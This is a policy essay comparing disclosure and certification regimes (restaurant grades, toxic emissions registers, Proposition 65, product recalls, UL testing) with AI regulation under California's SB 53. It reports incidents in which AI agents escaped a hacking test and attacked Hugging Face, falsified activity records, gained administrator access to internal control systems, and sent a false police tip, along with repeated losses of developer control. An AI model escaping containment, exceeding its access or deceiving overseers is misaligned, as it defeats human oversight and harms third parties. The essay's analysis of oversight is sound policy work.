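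The critics' argument is stronger, and the health effect remains unproven. They didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it is still reasonable to believe that customers responded to the grades. But the increase in scores is now harder to interpret. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens had become cleaner, and without that evidence, inspectors might just have marked more generously once a bad grade could hurt a business. A grade can strongly influence customers even if it measures the hazard poorly. According to the Transparency Policy Project, Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

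How customers receive the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, tested two ways of showing hygiene scores online. It found that posting the scores reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent compared with higher-scoring ones, and that a prominent alert about poor hygiene reduced them by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one.

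### Toxic emissions

After a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the US Congress required factories to publish their toxic chemical emissions every year. The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) calls the resulting register, launched in 1988, the most famous example of regulation by disclosure. Congress expected neighbours, consumers and environmental activists to pressure the factories, and set no new limits on emissions itself.

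Reported emissions fell by nearly half over roughly the programme's first decade. Its supporters attributed much of the decline to disclosure, but ordinary pollution limits on factories explain some of it. At oil refineries, for example, equipment installed to meet limits on other pollutants also cut toxic emissions.

Some of the reported decline in emissions may not have happened. Factories calculate and report their own emissions. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared these reports with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show reductions to match the large drops that companies reported. The register is still useful because even a false figure is public, and outsiders can check it against measurements of the nearby air. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a developer's account of a test on an unreleased model.

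The register also reached shareholders, whom companies had reason to fear. Shareholders can worry about a factory's future fines and lawsuits even if they live far from it. But *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) examined share prices in three highly polluting industries and found that the market's reaction to the figures varied by industry.

### Too many warnings

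California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, led to too many warnings. A business with at least ten employees must warn people before exposing them to any chemical on a state list of about 900 substances linked to cancer or reproductive harm. Very small exposures are exempt. For a substance that causes cancer, the exemption applies if lifetime exposure at that level would cause no more than one extra case per 100,000 people.

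The business has to prove that an exposure is below the limit. If it doesn't warn, private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of the penalty, which may reach $2,500 a day for each violation. The law has no penalty for an unnecessary warning. A sign is cheap, while measuring the exposure and defending the result in court can be expensive, so many businesses put up a sign without measuring. Californians see the warnings in car parks, hotels and restaurants. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when the beans are roasted, and the state exempted coffee the following year.

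A warning that appears on nearly everything can't help a customer choose. The law has still removed some hazards, because changing a product was cheaper for manufacturers than fighting a lawsuit or labelling the product as a cause of cancer. They reduced the lead in calcium supplements, for example, and took a toxic solvent out of correction fluid. Lawyers with a financial reason to look for violations contributed more to these changes than customers who read the warnings.

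A frontier developer could use the same defence. A statement that each new model "could contribute to cyberattacks" would be true and easy to make, but it wouldn't help a hospital work out which model to worry about.

### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider believe such failures are normal. Ho and colleagues count them among the toughest sceptics of disclosure and quote their conclusion that disclosure has been a "spectacular failure".

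Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a disclosure law works only if legislators choose the right information, the company presents it well, and the recipient reads it, understands it and makes a better decision because of it. Most people don't read mortgage papers or the terms of a website, and many who do can't follow them. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Shorter documents help only a little, because the decision itself is still difficult. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that legislators like disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of a rule that would work.

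Research on other industries gives some reason to doubt that disclosure helps. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which published ratings only slightly improved patients' choice of nursing homes, and another in which report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because they changed which patients hospitals treated.

Defenders of disclosure reply that a well-designed notice can be simple and reach people as they are deciding, like a grade in a restaurant window. They relied heavily on the Los Angeles restaurant grades, which even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated as a model of simplification. Their argument is weaker without the health effect, although the Yelp results still support it.

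Disclosure can work without ordinary consumers reading everything themselves. A journalist can use a table of emissions to report which factory in town pollutes most, and a large customer can employ someone to read technical reports. The evidence against disclosure comes mostly from ordinary people facing unfamiliar paperwork, so it applies less to a transparency report that rival developers and security researchers will study closely. But an expert who understands a report may still have no way to make the developer change anything.

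### Reporting to a regulator that can act

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act requires companies that make, import, distribute or sell household products to report hazards to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, an expert federal regulator with power over these companies. A company must report immediately when it has information that reasonably suggests that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, even if nobody has been hurt yet. "Immediately" means within 24 hours, though a company that is unsure may first investigate, normally for no more than ten working days.

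The Commission's staff assess the hazard and usually negotiate a recall, in which the company repairs or replaces the product or refunds the price. If the company refuses, the Commission can order these remedies after a hearing, or go to court over an imminent danger. Under the "Fast Track" programme, a company that is ready to start a recall within 20 working days can avoid a preliminary finding by staff that its product is hazardous. This gives companies a reason to report hazards early. The reports are generally confidential at first, so customers usually hear of the danger when they can also get a remedy.

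The Commission's rules also treat a company as knowing what it would have known if it had taken reasonable care to investigate complaints. A manager therefore can't avoid the duty to disclose by leaving complaints unread, but the rule doesn't require a company to look for dangers that nobody has noticed.

The system still depends on companies to report, and some wait too long. In December 2018 Peloton began receiving reports that one of its treadmills was pulling people and objects underneath it. By the time it told the Commission, it had more than 150 reports, including one of a child's death. In April 2021 the Commission publicly warned parents about the machine. Peloton called the warning inaccurate and misleading, but agreed to a recall less than three weeks later, and in 2023 it paid a penalty of about $19 million. Late reporting can also be a crime. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives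 of failing to report that the Chinese-made Gree dehumidifiers their company sold could catch fire.

A similar duty for AI would have required Calder to report its finding if the combination of hacking skill and doubtful safeguards counted as a substantial hazard. SB 53's incident rules mostly apply only after someone has been hurt, and the state office that receives the reports has no power to stop a release. The EU is closer to the product safety model, since the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. A recall works better for a model on the developer's own servers than for a treadmill in someone's basement, but it hardly works once the developer has published the weights and thousands of people have copied them.

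### Who could use Calder's finding

Whether disclosure would reduce the danger from Calder's model depends on who receives the information and what they can do with it.

| Recipient | Can they understand it? | What can they do? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Some can | Choose another developer, though little of the harm falls on them |
| Hospitals and water utilities | Often only with help | Strengthen their defences, and install repairs once these exist |
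| Makers of the flawed software | Yes, given the technical details | Repair the flaws |
| Investors | In outline | Press the managers to wait, if they fear lawsuits |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | If it has specialist staff | Alert other parts of government |
| European Commission | With the AI Office's specialists | Restrict the model or order its withdrawal in the EU |

The makers of the flawed software could do the most good in the three weeks before release, but they need details that Calder may lawfully remove from its public report. A private warning would therefore help them more than a published summary. Nobody outside Calder can repair the safeguards, so only someone able to delay the release, or to make going ahead worse for Calder than delaying, could reduce that part of the danger.

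Even a capable recipient needs accurate information, so Calder has to have run the tests, and someone has to be able to check its account of them. Calder also needs a reason to keep trivial warnings out of its reports, or officials will learn to ignore its warnings as Californians ignore the warning signs in car parks.

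## What has disclosure revealed and missed about frontier models?

California's SB 53 has been in force for nearly a year, since 1 January 2026. In that time, a watchdog group used OpenAI's published documents to accuse the company of breaking its own safety promises. But the law did not cover the year's most notorious incident, in which OpenAI's models attacked another company.

### A promise that outsiders could check

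In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, with a report on its hazards. OpenAI wrote there that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached "High" hacking ability, a level defined in the company's own framework. It couldn't rule this out, so it treated the model as if it had. Paying customers could use the model for everyday programming, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company held back full automated access and kept riskier security work for vetted professionals. A hospital's IT manager could learn from the report that a possibly dangerous tool was on sale and that its maker was unsure how dangerous it was.

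Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release violated SB 53. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high hacking ability, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these in place before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The company said it had tried to clarify this in the report on the new model, which gave a narrower account of when the safeguards were necessary.

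The Midas Project needed both documents to make this accusation. The framework showed what OpenAI had promised, and the model report showed that the promise might apply. But outsiders couldn't settle the dispute, because they had no access to OpenAI's systems and OpenAI was interpreting its own unclear sentence. The ambiguity favoured OpenAI, as it would any developer that words its commitments loosely.

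Other developers' compliance is harder to determine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at an August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Outsiders can't read the confidential reports that go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the office's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027.

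*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, judges SB 53 mainly by the evidence it will produce. Legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this problem by letting developers design their own precautions but requiring them to disclose the evidence behind them, so that later laws can be based on it. How well this works depends a good deal on how officials carry out the law, including how much detail they expect in a framework and how they sort urgent incident reports from trivial ones.

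Several contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the law after doing their work on the report. One writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another works at Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

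OpenAI had lost control of its models, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

The rule on models that deceive their developer fits the incident most closely. METR, a non-profit that investigated with OpenAI's permission, found that the agents had falsified some records of their activity. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed this test to measure hacking, so the exclusion may not apply. Someone would still have had to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. An official who wanted a report could have argued that it did, but Snow's office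 took a narrower view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the earlier, vetoed SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that it would also have started work on mandatory audits and on measures to prevent a loss of control. Both supporters of the bill may be right, but its yearly audits would only have begun in 2026, and we can only guess whether an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's monitoring by July.

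The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

| 2026 | Inside OpenAI | In public |
|---|---|---|
| May | The agents' activity leading up to the attack begins; OpenAI detects some irregularities | Nothing |
| 8–13 July | The attack takes place and staff don't notice | Nothing |
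| 16–17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | Hugging Face discloses the incident |
| 19–20 July | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff find evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible | Nothing new |
| 21 July | | OpenAI accepts responsibility |
| 29 July | | Hugging Face publishes a technical account |
| 5 August | | OpenAI staff give further details at a security conference |
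| 26 August | | OpenAI publishes a 37-page report; METR and Redwood Research, another research group, publish 91 pages |

OpenAI told the public within a day of learning what had happened. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days, until 4 August, to file a confidential report. A reporting duty would therefore not have made the news public any sooner.

Mandatory disclosure could have made more difference to incidents that OpenAI didn't announce. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that tied the company's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI hadn't disclosed. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed for four advocacy groups that are suing five developers, collects other cases from the press. In one, an agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and in another, an Anthropic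 model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The groups want a court to restrain the companies, so they have an incentive to choose alarming examples, but the targets vary widely. A duty to report only injuries or catastrophic harm would probably miss most of these incidents.

### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI set the terms of METR and Redwood's investigation. It limited them to a short period before the attack was discovered (18 days according to Mission Local, one week according to Forlini). Both groups agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and repaired them. Calvin praised their report but said it left open what the company knew and when. OpenAI conceded in its own report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

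Forlini also found that OpenAI's report left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions could help outsiders judge whether the company had encouraged the behaviour or been surprised by it.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has tried to get more information. He announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, ABC News reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

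The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The court has yet to rule on these claims. According to Digital Compliance Bureau's *California v. OpenAI*, OpenAI disputes the case and points out that it has published technical reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards.

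The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53, but the case relies heavily on what OpenAI had told the public. Bonta alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments, then failed to follow its own policies. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) summarises this part of the suit as an accusation of deceptive safety claims, which would be harder to bring against a company that had promised nothing.

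### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53. In August 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom that California shouldn't pass any AI law that might drive start-ups out of the state. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a large sum to a political fund that supports federal rules in place of state ones, Kim (2026) noted on the South Korean news site iNews24.

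A year later, on 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was the first major AI developer to do so. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development. Fortune (2026) notes that these requirements would go beyond reporting.

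The Hugging Face attack shows why reporting alone wouldn't be enough. Every deadline in SB 53 starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI took a week to discover this one. A company with poor monitoring has less to report than a careful rival, so it would look safer if reporting were the only requirement.

OpenAI says it wants developers to find problems early, respond quickly and share what they learn. With no broad federal law expected soon, it now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could become a national standard. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to ask for the new duty. It was already tightening its monitoring after the attack, so the duty would burden it relatively little and would also bind its competitors. It could also expect legislators to act even if it didn't ask.

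Its proposal is also narrow, covering only incidents in which a model could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. The Hugging Face incident fits that description, but a false tip to the police or an attack on the developer itself would not. The Attorney General's complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. That might be the more worrying event, since those systems help keep the models under control.

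### Models that stay inside the company

The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI used only internally, so the company never had to publish a transparency report on it. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has since gone on sale.

Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Testing this way makes sense because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. But the test environment then has to prevent the harm that the safeguards would normally prevent. The published model reports contain a lot of information about protections that these versions didn't have.

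Large developers send the state confidential assessments of internal use, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These might not have revealed the danger either. A company that believed its test environment was secure could honestly report that a hacking test posed little catastrophic risk, and officials would have no reason to ask more questions.

To close this gap, Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. This automation would happen inside a company, possibly months before any release, so a report on release day would come too late to be much use.

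OpenAI gave METR about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the reasoning the models wrote down as they went, and METR called this an excellent precedent for independent investigations. With transcripts, investigators can check a company's account of an incident against what the models did. But this access depends on the company's goodwill, and OpenAI chose which dates the transcripts covered.

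Together, these proposals suggest that a useful report on internal models would cover which unreleased models the developer's staff were testing or using, which safeguards the developer had switched off, and how it monitored the models. The report would also include how often the developer had lost control of a model, even when nobody was hurt, because near misses show officials the same weaknesses that accidents do.

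The main objection to requiring a full report on every loss of control is the volume of reports. If one company lost control more than 80 times, many of those events may have been trivial, and an office that receives a full report on each could overlook a serious one. The developer could instead send a count with a line on each event, and write a full report only when a model reached someone else's systems or tampered with the company's own controls. The EU's code of practice already covers serious cybersecurity breaches in which nobody is hurt.

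Developers will also object that an account of their experiments would reveal to competitors what they are building. This is a fair reason to keep parts of the account confidential, but not to withhold it from officials.

### When disclosure helps attackers

Transparency reports can also help attackers. If Calder published the flaws its model had found in hospital software, criminals could exploit them before the hospitals patched the software. A description of how the team got past the model's refusals would be just as useful to them. A foreign intelligence service could learn which company's weights are worth stealing even from a general statement that Calder's model is unusually good at hacking.

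The harm a disclosure does depends on its detail and timing. Hugging Face published a technical account 13 days after disclosing the attack, and included lines of code and evidence from its own systems. OpenAI's report came four weeks later and contained no code. Hugging Face, the victim, evidently thought that other companies needed the details to defend themselves. OpenAI may have had weaknesses that it hadn't finished repairing, but outsiders can't tell whether that was why it left out code.

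Developers and legislators have three main answers to this danger, and each costs the public some of its ability to check.

The simplest way for disclosure to miss information is redaction, which SB 53 allows. The public can't tell whether a company removed a passage because it would help a criminal or because it would embarrass the company. California has no auditor who routinely reads the unredacted version. If the Attorney General's account is right, OpenAI redacted even some of what it gave to his investigators.

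A developer can instead tell officials in confidence. SB 53 instructs the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for developers, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials can then see details that would be unsafe to publish, and compare incidents at several companies. But customers, investors and journalists can't put pressure on a company over something they don't know about, or tell whether officials have acted. The figure of 80 losses of control became public only because the Attorney General included it in a lawsuit. An office that collects details of the most dangerous models also becomes a target for spies.

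The last option is to warn defenders before everyone else. Security researchers have done this for years with ordinary software. They tell the maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a set period, often 90 days, which gives the maker time and a reason to fix it. OpenAI applied part of this idea to GPT-5.3-Codex when it gave vetted security professionals early access to the riskier uses. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos followed similar logic.

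Early access helps the people who can act on the hazard, but the developer decides who qualifies as a defender. A large software company will be included, while a rural hospital or a researcher who criticizes the developer may not be. A publication deadline would limit the secrecy, but it suits software flaws better than model abilities, because a software maker can repair a flaw within 90 days, while the model will remain just as good at finding new ones.

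These methods work best in combination. The public can safely know that a model has a dangerous ability, how sure the developer is and what kind of safeguards it uses, as the GPT-5.3-Codex report showed. The makers of flawed software need the technical details at once, and officials need enough information to judge whether the developer is handling the problem. Little of this requires complete secrecy except working instructions that an attacker could follow.

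### Two verdicts on SB 53

Critics of SB 53 say that disclosure without verification records only what companies intend to do. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check whether they keep them. ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough".

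This was a good prediction. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, raised the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, the victim disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and reporters uncovered the case of the German website. Apart from the documents the Midas Project compared, none of this information came from a report that SB 53 required.

Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* predicted that the state would depend on them to learn whether companies were complying. But the law's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed strange activity on the company's network might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed which employees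 were eligible and weakened safeguards that critics of the industry had wanted.

Supporters answer that the law was never meant to certify safety. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes it as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public commitments that others can monitor and enforce, and to gather information for later policy. Lawfare adds that the law reaches developers that had lagged behind, such as xAI, which critics had faulted for opaque safety testing. The law changes much more for developers that had published little than for the leading companies, which already published most of these documents and so face little extra cost.

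The record supports the critics on verification. The year's most important facts came out because a victim spoke up, a company chose to cooperate or a prosecutor used his subpoena power. Otherwise the public would know very little about what OpenAI's unreleased models had done. But the supporters are right that a written promise has value even when nobody routinely checks it. The Midas Project could quote OpenAI's framework against the company, and the Attorney General can ask a court to compare the company's assurances with its conduct.

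An auditor with access to OpenAI's systems could have established which safeguards were running when GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale. A court would still have had to decide whether the framework's ambiguous sentence required more than those safeguards.

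## Why did private certification work for electrical goods?

Advocates of private certification for AI often cite the American testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, calls UL their favourite reply to critics. UL's marks are on billions of products, and the company at first grew with very little help from the law.

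### A laboratory that insurers wanted

William Henry Merrill was a young electrical engineer who inspected buildings for an association of Boston fire insurers. He suggested that the association test new electrical equipment before the public could buy it, but it turned him down. Insurers in Chicago were considering refusing to cover the city's 1893 World's Fair, which ran miles of new wiring close to flammable walls of jute and plaster. They hired Merrill to inspect the wiring and, partly because of his work, agreed to insure the fair. UL's own history, *Engineering Progress* (2019), recounts that insurers and some equipment manufacturers then backed him to open a laboratory above a Chicago fire station in 1894.

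A shared laboratory saved each insurer from investigating every new lamp and switch on its own. It was also cheap. Merrill started with $350 of equipment, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*, and in 1895 his team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

UL's first official test was of an asbestos paper whose maker described it as fireproof and non-absorbent. The paper failed because, although it was fireproof, Merrill found that it absorbed moisture and couldn't serve as insulation. UL's later work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. UL had competently tested for the danger that worried fire insurers, and the material did resist fire, but its dust killed people who inhaled it.

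### How UL tests a product

UL published its first written standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903, and has since written more than 1,700. A standard sets out the tests a type of product must undergo and the results it must achieve. In the early decades, a manufacturer applied for a test, described the product and sent samples. Engineers then tried to make the samples fail by burning, corroding, dropping or exploding them. In 1916 this took a month on average, though some products took six. A council of outside experts, many of them from insurance companies, reviewed the findings. Manufacturers paid for the test whether or not their product passed, and about half did.

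Even if a sample passes its tests, later units may not be as safe if the factory has switched to cheaper wire. In 1906 UL therefore began a label service that combined a mark on the product with factory inspections. An inspector checked the first batch against a handbook written for that product and then returned regularly, and the laboratory repeated its tests at least once a year. By the early 1920s UL had inspectors in 68 cities.

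Between 1915 and 1923, UL went from issuing 50 million labels a year to 50 million a month. Much of this growth came after 1917, when UL separated its finances from the insurers and began to rely on manufacturers' fees, which created an obvious conflict of interest.

### Why manufacturers wanted the mark

Insurers gave manufacturers their first reason to seek the UL mark. UL sent favourable results to the insurance organisations that subscribed to its bulletins, and underwriters used the label when judging how likely a building was to burn. Criticism from the laboratory could also put pressure on manufacturers. When Merrill circulated a report that found fault with several standard sprinklers, their makers came to see him and began making the improvements it recommended.

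Building codes added to the pressure. The National Fire Protection Association, which Merrill joined and later led, used UL's data in its model codes. A builder who wanted to satisfy the local inspector had good reason to buy equipment that UL had approved. Retailers also had reason to prefer UL-marked goods, since a shop that sold a dangerous appliance could face refunds and lawsuits.

Federal law came much later and covers only part of the market. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work, requires a recognised laboratory to approve certain equipment before employers use it. The list in OSHA's *Type of Products Requiring NRTL Approval* includes electrical equipment and automatic sprinklers. The current rules for recognising laboratories date from 1988, and by 2020 there were 19 recognised companies, according to Intertek's *Testing and Certification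 in North America* (2020). A manufacturer that dislikes UL can therefore go to a competitor. OSHA audits the laboratories and can revoke their recognition, but it doesn't test the equipment itself.

No federal law requires a household toaster to carry a safety certification mark. For most household goods, the demand for certification still comes from retailers, insurers and local codes.

### The hoverboard fires

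Hoverboards, which are two-wheeled electric boards, became popular in 2015, and some of their lithium-ion batteries overheated and caught fire. Amazon notes that hoverboards were unregulated at the time. That December it began requiring sellers to prove that their boards had safety certification, according to Quartz's *The US government recommends hoverboard users keep a fire extinguisher nearby*.

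No seller could honestly claim that a complete hoverboard was certified as safe. Laboratories had certified some parts, such as battery packs, but a sound battery can still burn if the charger or surrounding circuit pushes it beyond its safe limits. In January 2016 the chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission called any safety mark on a whole hoverboard "bogus", as reported in The Next Web's *Safety commission says any hoverboard certification is misleading or fake* (2016).

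UL launched the UL 2272 standard in February. It covers the battery, charger and electrical drive train in combination, but not the risk of a rider falling off. At first it was an "outline of investigation", a set of criteria that UL writes itself for a product without an established standard. By the end of the year it had become a consensus national standard in the United States and Canada, according to UL (2017).

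On 18 February the Commission's acting head of compliance wrote to manufacturers, importers and retailers, citing consumer reports of 52 fires in 24 states in the previous eleven weeks, which had destroyed two homes and a car (Howell, 2016). UL 2272 was still officially voluntary, but he warned that his staff considered any board that didn't meet it defective, and might seize it at the border or seek a recall.

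UL certified the first board on 10 May, so for nearly three months careful companies had a standard to meet but could not get a certificate. In July ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards. CPSC's *Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards Recalled by 10 Firms Due to Fire Hazard* (2016) adds that, at the Commission's request, the Chinese online marketplace Alibaba had begun to require certificates from hoverboard sellers.

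UL and the Commission learned from the fire reports which product to examine. The Commission could then rely on UL 2272 instead of writing its own definition of a safe hoverboard, which could have taken years. A standard alone wouldn't have stopped importers from selling cheap hoverboards to people who had never heard of UL, but the threat of seizure gave those importers a reason to comply.

Two years later Robert Kaye (2018), the Commission's director of compliance, counted 283 fires or overheating incidents since December 2015. They overwhelmingly involved boards that didn't meet the standard, including one that local officials blamed for a house fire in which two children died. Reports fell from about 20 a month before Howell's letter to about 10 a month after it. The standard probably explains some of the drop, but the craze had also faded, and nobody published how many of the boards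 in use met the standard and how many didn't.

Certified hoverboards could be dangerous too. In 2023 Jetson recalled about 53,000 boards with a UL certification label. CPSC's *Jetson Electric Bikes Recalls 42-Volt Rogue Self-Balancing Scooters/Hoverboards* (2023) describes a house fire that started at one of them and killed two sisters, aged 10 and 15. Investigators never determined the cause. The standard may have missed a fault, the factory may have departed from the tested design, or something else may have gone wrong.

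### Compulsory testing for children's products

US law makes private testing compulsory for children's products. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint, and the following year Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act. A company that makes or imports a product for children aged 12 or under must have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted. If the samples pass, the company issues a certificate that the product meets the safety rules. It must test again after any material change to the product, and usually at least once a year while production continues.

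The government sets the safety limits, and laboratories test whether products meet them. For example, the limit for lead in most parts of a toy is 100 parts per million. A laboratory must hold international accreditation before the Commission will accept it. A manufacturer's own laboratory can qualify, but only if the Commission is satisfied that managers can't influence the results.

This system suits hazards that buyers can't see. A parent can't detect lead by looking at a toy, and a small importer might never test for it unless the law required it. A dishonest factory can still send good samples to the laboratory and ship worse toys, so the Commission also inspects imports.

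### What UL now certifies in AI

UL Solutions, which now runs UL's certification business, began certifying AI products in November 2025. It uses UL 3115, which UL Solutions (2025) describes as its own criteria for a technology that lacks an established standard. UL 2272 had the same status when it first appeared. UL 3115 includes criteria for robustness, privacy, transparency and human oversight.

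UL Solutions (2026) awarded the first two certificates in March 2026, one to Qcells software that manages energy use in data centres and the other to Omniconn's platform for running large buildings. Both products have a defined job, unlike frontier models, for which UL has announced no certificates.

UL's chief scientist, Robert Slone, said in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company was doing this work "entirely through document review". In the same interview he said that it tests how a system responds under different conditions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the first is more specific. He also said that a certificate applies to one version of a product, for one use, at one point in time, and that UL doesn't declare AI safe in general.

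The contract terms limit the certificate further. Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), it lasts three years, with a yearly check, and becomes invalid if the customer fails to notify UL of a change to the product. It doesn't cover other products that incorporate the certified one. If Calder had its model certified and a hospital bought a booking assistant built on that model, the assistant would be uncertified. If UL reviewed only documents, it would know how long Calder's safeguards withstood a determined user only if Calder had tested this and reported the result.

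Other bodies certify companies instead of products. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and who is responsible for what, but a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received this certification.

UL has also certified a robot that scans supermarket shelves. The tests covered fire, electric shock and whether the robot moves safely around people, according to IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*. These hazards are close to the ones UL has always tested for.

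### How frontier models differ

A toaster's design can stay the same for years, and inspectors visit the factory to make sure it does. AI developers retrain their models, rewrite the standing instructions and adjust the filters that block dangerous requests, often without customers noticing. If a test took a month, as UL's did in 1916, the product might change several times before the result arrived.

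Certifiers can probably adapt to this. Weil suggests that insurers treat routine updates as part of what they have already assessed, and reassess when a developer starts a new frontier training run, publishes the weights or finds an ability that nobody had evaluated. A certifier could use the same rule. Software also has one advantage over hardware. A factory inspector cannot check every toaster, but every copy of a model's weights is identical, so a tester with access to the developer's servers can confirm that the version on sale is the one it examined.

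Certifiers will find it harder to catch up with unknown ways of failing. Electrical goods mostly fail by overheating, sparking or giving shocks, and engineers know how to provoke all three. But UL still missed the danger of asbestos dust, and it wrote the hoverboard standard only after boards had burned. A frontier model can acquire abilities that its developer discovers only after training, and no list of intended uses covers everything people will try. Certifiers can still learn from small accidents. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, and it showed them what to look for in other developers' test environments. But the first accident of a new kind could be a catastrophe. This difference from electrical goods seems likely to last, because each more capable generation of models may fail in new ways.

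Frontier models also have to withstand people who are trying to defeat their safeguards, whereas household appliances do not. By the 1920s UL's burglary department was testing how well alarms resisted break-ins, and UL now rates safes by how many minutes they hold out against skilled people with particular tools. A certifier could rate a model's safeguards by the hours of expert work needed to get past them. Such a rating might not stay accurate for long, because once someone publishes a way past a model's refusals, anyone can use it until the developer blocks it, while a burglar has to break into each safe separately.

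Agreed standards are lacking partly because they take time to develop. UL tested products for nine years before it published its first standard, and UL 2272 went from UL's own criteria to a national standard within a year. Standards for protecting a model's weights or monitoring its agents could develop similarly, because security engineers already have a fair idea of good practice. It is much harder to agree on how much hacking skill makes a model too dangerous to release. Doctors had studied lead poisoning for decades before Congress set its limit for lead in toys. There is no comparable evidence on hacking skill, and even if there were, someone would have to weigh how much a model helps defenders against how much it helps criminals.

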